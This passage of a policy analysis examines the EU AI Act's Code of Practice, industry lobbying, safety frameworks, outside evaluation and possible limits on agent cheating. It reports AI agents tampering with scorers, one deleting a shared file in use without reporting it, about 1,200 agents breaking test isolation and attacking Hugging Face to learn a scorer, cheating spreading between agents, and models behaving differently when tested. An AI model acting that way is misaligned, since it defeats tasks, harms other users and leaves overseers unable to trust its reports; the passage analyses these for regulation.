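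The companies still had privileged access. The European Commission invited model providers, as the "main addressees" of the Code, to separate workshops with the chairs. It promised all participants high-level minutes, but sources later said that participants never got them, according to *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published before the Code was final.

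About 350 other organisations took part through working groups and crowded plenary meetings. They had to submit questions in advance and could not unmute themselves or write comments during the meetings. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the human rights organisation Article 19, only minor changes were possible. Other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers overall, as Google complained in January 2025, but the developers had more direct access to the people writing the text.

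The two campaign groups also obtained lobbying papers from Google and Microsoft. Both companies asked the drafters, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the risks that providers must assess to an optional list. The third draft made that change. This evidence links companies' requests to a change in the text more closely than anything published about JTC 21, but it doesn't show that the companies caused the change or that the change was wrong.

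The drafters had a legal reason to narrow the list. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, but even a fairly simple model can discriminate against job applicants. In a statement published with the final text, the chairs said they had faced "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They also called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

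Their final text partly restored what the third draft had removed. Providers must consider risks to fundamental rights, including discrimination, when they look for systemic risks. But they must always assess only four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The Code was voluntary, which gave companies further influence. One civil society representative told the investigators that the Code would be "a joke" if the providers didn't sign it, so the drafters had to offer them enough to get them to sign. Even experts with no financial interest might therefore have stayed close to what companies would accept.

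### What the safety chapter borrowed and what it added

The safety chapter is structured much like the companies' own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first well-known one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. In each framework, a company describes dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and commits to stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain level.

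Under the European Commission's chapter, each provider defines its own "systemic risk tiers". These must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider then explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and may release the model only if that risk is acceptable.

The Code gives the AI Office no common threshold, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same model. One might require stronger safeguards once the model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, and the other only once the novice could finish the work without an expert. Both tiers are measurable, though the AI Office can question the companies' reasons for choosing them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that such wide discretion for providers, together with industry's role in standard-setting, could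 weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

The Code defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced AI models accept as the best way to assess and reduce the risks. With 5 to 15 such providers, that could be close to what they already do. The Commission's request for standards uses "state of the art" to mean accepted good practice, but the Code uses the term more strictly, to mean the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice.

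The stricter term applies mainly to measurement. Providers must use "at least state-of-the-art" methods to test models and estimate risks, but their safety measures need only be "appropriate", which can mean best practice. According to a recital, appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art. Even so, providers have more room to argue about the standard their safety measures must meet than the one for testing.

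Another clause lets a provider skip certain steps, including outside evaluation, if its new model is no more capable or dangerous than a "safe reference model". Any model already on the market when the Code appeared can qualify, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The provider also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, including its parameters, the numbers that training produces. The exemption is easier for incumbents to use because they have this knowledge of their own older models, while a newcomer would need another developer to share it.

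The chapter also requires steps that companies had previously taken only voluntarily, if at all. Before release, qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model. After release, the company must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version, to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, to the chains of thought. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and usually may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework. It must also report serious incidents by set deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

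CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) already uses the chapter's testing rule to compare eight developers, including Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, none of which is listed as a signatory.

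The nearest American counterpart is a California law of 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they have incorporated official standards and industry best practice, and report critical safety incidents. Its publication requirement is firmer than that of the Code, under which companies publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. But the California law only requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, whereas signatories of the Code must normally appoint some. Both let companies choose their own thresholds.

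### Five models and three possible ceilings

A committee that wanted to write current practice into a standard would first have to decide whose practice to use. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks by taking shortcuts that defeat the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the program that scores it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

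Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. The table applies three possible ceilings to five of those models, set at the worst, median and best rates among the five. The table is an illustration, not a proposed standard.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate | Ceiling at 62.8% | Ceiling at 8.0% | Ceiling at 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
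| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | Passes | Fails | Fails |

A ceiling at the worst rate would change nothing, just as the seat test changed nothing because ordinary car seats already passed it. A ceiling at the median would force changes to two models, and a ceiling at the best rate would force changes to four. Each of the three would match what some company on the market already does. One of Google's two models is near the middle and the other is at the bottom, so even a single company may not have one current practice.

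The choice of models matters as much as the choice of ceiling, because the committee could make the same ceiling look lenient or severe by changing which models it counts. Two of these five models exceed a ceiling of 8.0 per cent, compared with about twelve of the full 20.

Cheating is only one hazard. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, in Gray Swan's tests. If a standard required the best result on every test, perhaps no existing model would pass.

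### A target tied to the best result

A target based on the best demonstrated result would make it harder for developers to claim that nobody can do better. Japan's Top Runner scheme set energy-efficiency targets this way, but energy efficiency is easier to measure than cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of Gray Swan's runs, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the test can't clearly distinguish it from a model that cheated in 8.0 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model cheats in fewer than 0.8 per cent of cases, a laboratory would need about 375 independent runs with no cheating.

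Developers can also change the result by changing the instructions. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest warning against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though some of the warnings made four models cheat more. A standard would have to specify the wording of the instructions and require warnings in the test to match those in the product. It would also have to count completed tasks, because an agent could avoid cheating by giving up immediately. The tests would have to stay secret, as Gray Swan's do, or developers could train their models to pass them. Even secrecy may not be enough, because some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, much as Volkswagen's software did.

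A strict target could also remove competitors. According to Faisal, the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 per cent of runs. Of the 20 models, only those from OpenAI and Anthropic would meet an immediate ceiling of 4.1 per cent, so both companies might support the ceiling for commercial as well as safety reasons. A later deadline would help others catch up only if they could learn how the leaders had reduced cheating. The authority could require the leaders to share their methods, though that would weaken their incentive to invest in better ones.

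### Review dates and revision after incidents

A fixed review date prevents a weak limit from staying in place just because no one revisits it. The chairs asked the Commission to review and update the safety chapter regularly, for example every two years. The Code already requires each company to reassess its framework at least once a year and, in most cases, to update the report on its most capable models every six months. But these reviews cover the company's own documents, so if every company's framework has the same weakness, only a revision of the Code will correct it.

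Reviews also give lobbyists another opportunity. The campaign groups complained that rewriting had weakened the third draft. One remedy is to keep the existing limit unless the reviewers publish evidence for loosening it. Frequent changes are also expensive for a small company, which may have one person to follow them while a large developer has a team. Reviewers could revise the tests often and the safety limits less often, so that a company doesn't have to redesign its product at every review.

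Some incidents need a response in less than two years. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a hacking test that was supposed to keep them apart. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

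A limit on cheating by single agents would not have covered this kind of cooperation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested about 20,000 agents and found that those that rarely cheated alone cheated in 94 per cent of cases after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. A model could therefore meet a strict limit when tested alone but far exceed it in a team.

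The Code can require a company to revise its safety report after an incident, even one involving a competitor's similar model. To use incidents to improve the rules, the AI Office would need the power to reopen the Code and enough shared data to find patterns. Medical registries provide such data for hip implants, but no comparable registry exists for advanced AI.

Automatic revision could give companies a reason to call incidents minor faults if they expect every report to bring stricter rules. Officials might also write a rule that fits the last incident too closely to prevent the next one. The Decoder reports that the British institute warned that cheating could do more harm as models become more capable, even if the rate stays the same. Reviewers would therefore have to consider the severity of cheating as well as its frequency. Publishing incident reports without the companies' names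 would let small developers learn from failures they could not afford to investigate themselves.

### Outside testing with access to the model

Most of these safeguards depend on someone other than the developer being able to measure what a model does. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation. OpenAI first gave METR's team two days on the premises. After the team reported problems with the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. METR writes that the broader data greatly strengthened its report. But OpenAI chose which dates the team could examine, and the extra access depended on OpenAI's goodwill.

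The Code would make such access depend less on companies' goodwill, since it requires them to give evaluators adequate time and resources and suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. But a company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, as long as it takes the extra uncertainty into account. The public call for evaluators might last only 20 business days. If there are few qualified evaluators, companies could use this exception often.

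Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large AI companies, wants future versions of the Code to give more detailed guidance on outside evaluation and strong legal protection for evaluators. Evaluators also need an income that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies they test. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers. The Code's definition of an independent evaluator rules out financial dependence on the provider but doesn't specify how much business would count as dependence.

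Giving evaluators a version of a model without safeguards is risky, because someone could steal or misuse it. Cost is also a problem for smaller companies. METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI in a single investigation. A start-up might be unable to offer that much, or to compete with larger firms for the few good evaluators. The Code lets small companies ask the AI Office for support, but does not guarantee it. A public laboratory could test their models for free and charge large developers according to their revenue.

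### Affiliations and paid outside experts

Disclosing affiliations would expose the kind of coordination some JTC 21 members described. The Code's drafters were publicly known, but a representative of the European Writers' Council told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had to write down the names on her screen and look them up afterwards.

The investigators also found that the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process had ties to model providers. Microsoft named Wavestone, the lead consultancy, a partner of the year while Wavestone was working on the Code. Wavestone declined to specify its tasks, and a specialist in conflicts of interest told the investigators that such ties are not necessarily a conflict. A useful disclosure rule would therefore cover clients and funders as well as current employers. It should also cover shares and recent jobs, because researchers often move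 between AI companies.

Disclosing ties to AI developers doesn't give a standards committee expertise it lacks. It could reduce the committee's expertise if officials used the disclosures to exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, since many of those people know how advanced models fail. Limiting industry's seats can also leave a committee with independent members who lack the evidence to challenge a company's claims.

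Paying outside experts addresses that weakness, provided they have enough money to run their own tests. The credits that METR used in one investigation were worth about as much as the EU's annual grant to ETUC for all its work on standards. Fees from the largest developers could fund a pool of experts, and a public body could choose the experts and their tasks. If the companies made those choices, the experts would have a reason to avoid findings the companies disliked. If every developer paid the same fee, it would take a larger share of small developers' income.

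### A credible public fallback

Developers have less reason to accept a strict text if refusing has no consequences. The Commission cannot currently threaten to impose common specifications for these models under Article 41, because it must first have requested a harmonised standard. The 2024 Act also let the Commission write common rules if the Code was late or inadequate, but the Commission has since declared the Code adequate and would find it awkward to argue the opposite without new evidence.

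The Commission could start by requesting a standard for these models and preparing its own text in case the committee's draft falls short. It would need staff able to write that text. In 2025 the chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, with 200 people working on the Act as a whole. They also asked for faster recruitment and higher pay, since the office competes with AI companies for the same specialists.

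A fallback text could do harm if officials wrote it in a hurry or copied the leading company's framework because it was the only detailed one available. Developers might also withhold new models from the EU. That would be costly for them, but the Commission may still be reluctant to risk it.

The effect on smaller companies depends partly on which companies the rules cover. The chairs warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon apply to hundreds of models instead of a handful, and asked the Commission to raise it or take capabilities into account. A higher threshold would spare companies whose models are well behind the leaders. But the threshold shouldn't depend on computing power alone, because better training methods can make a model trained with less computing power just as dangerous.
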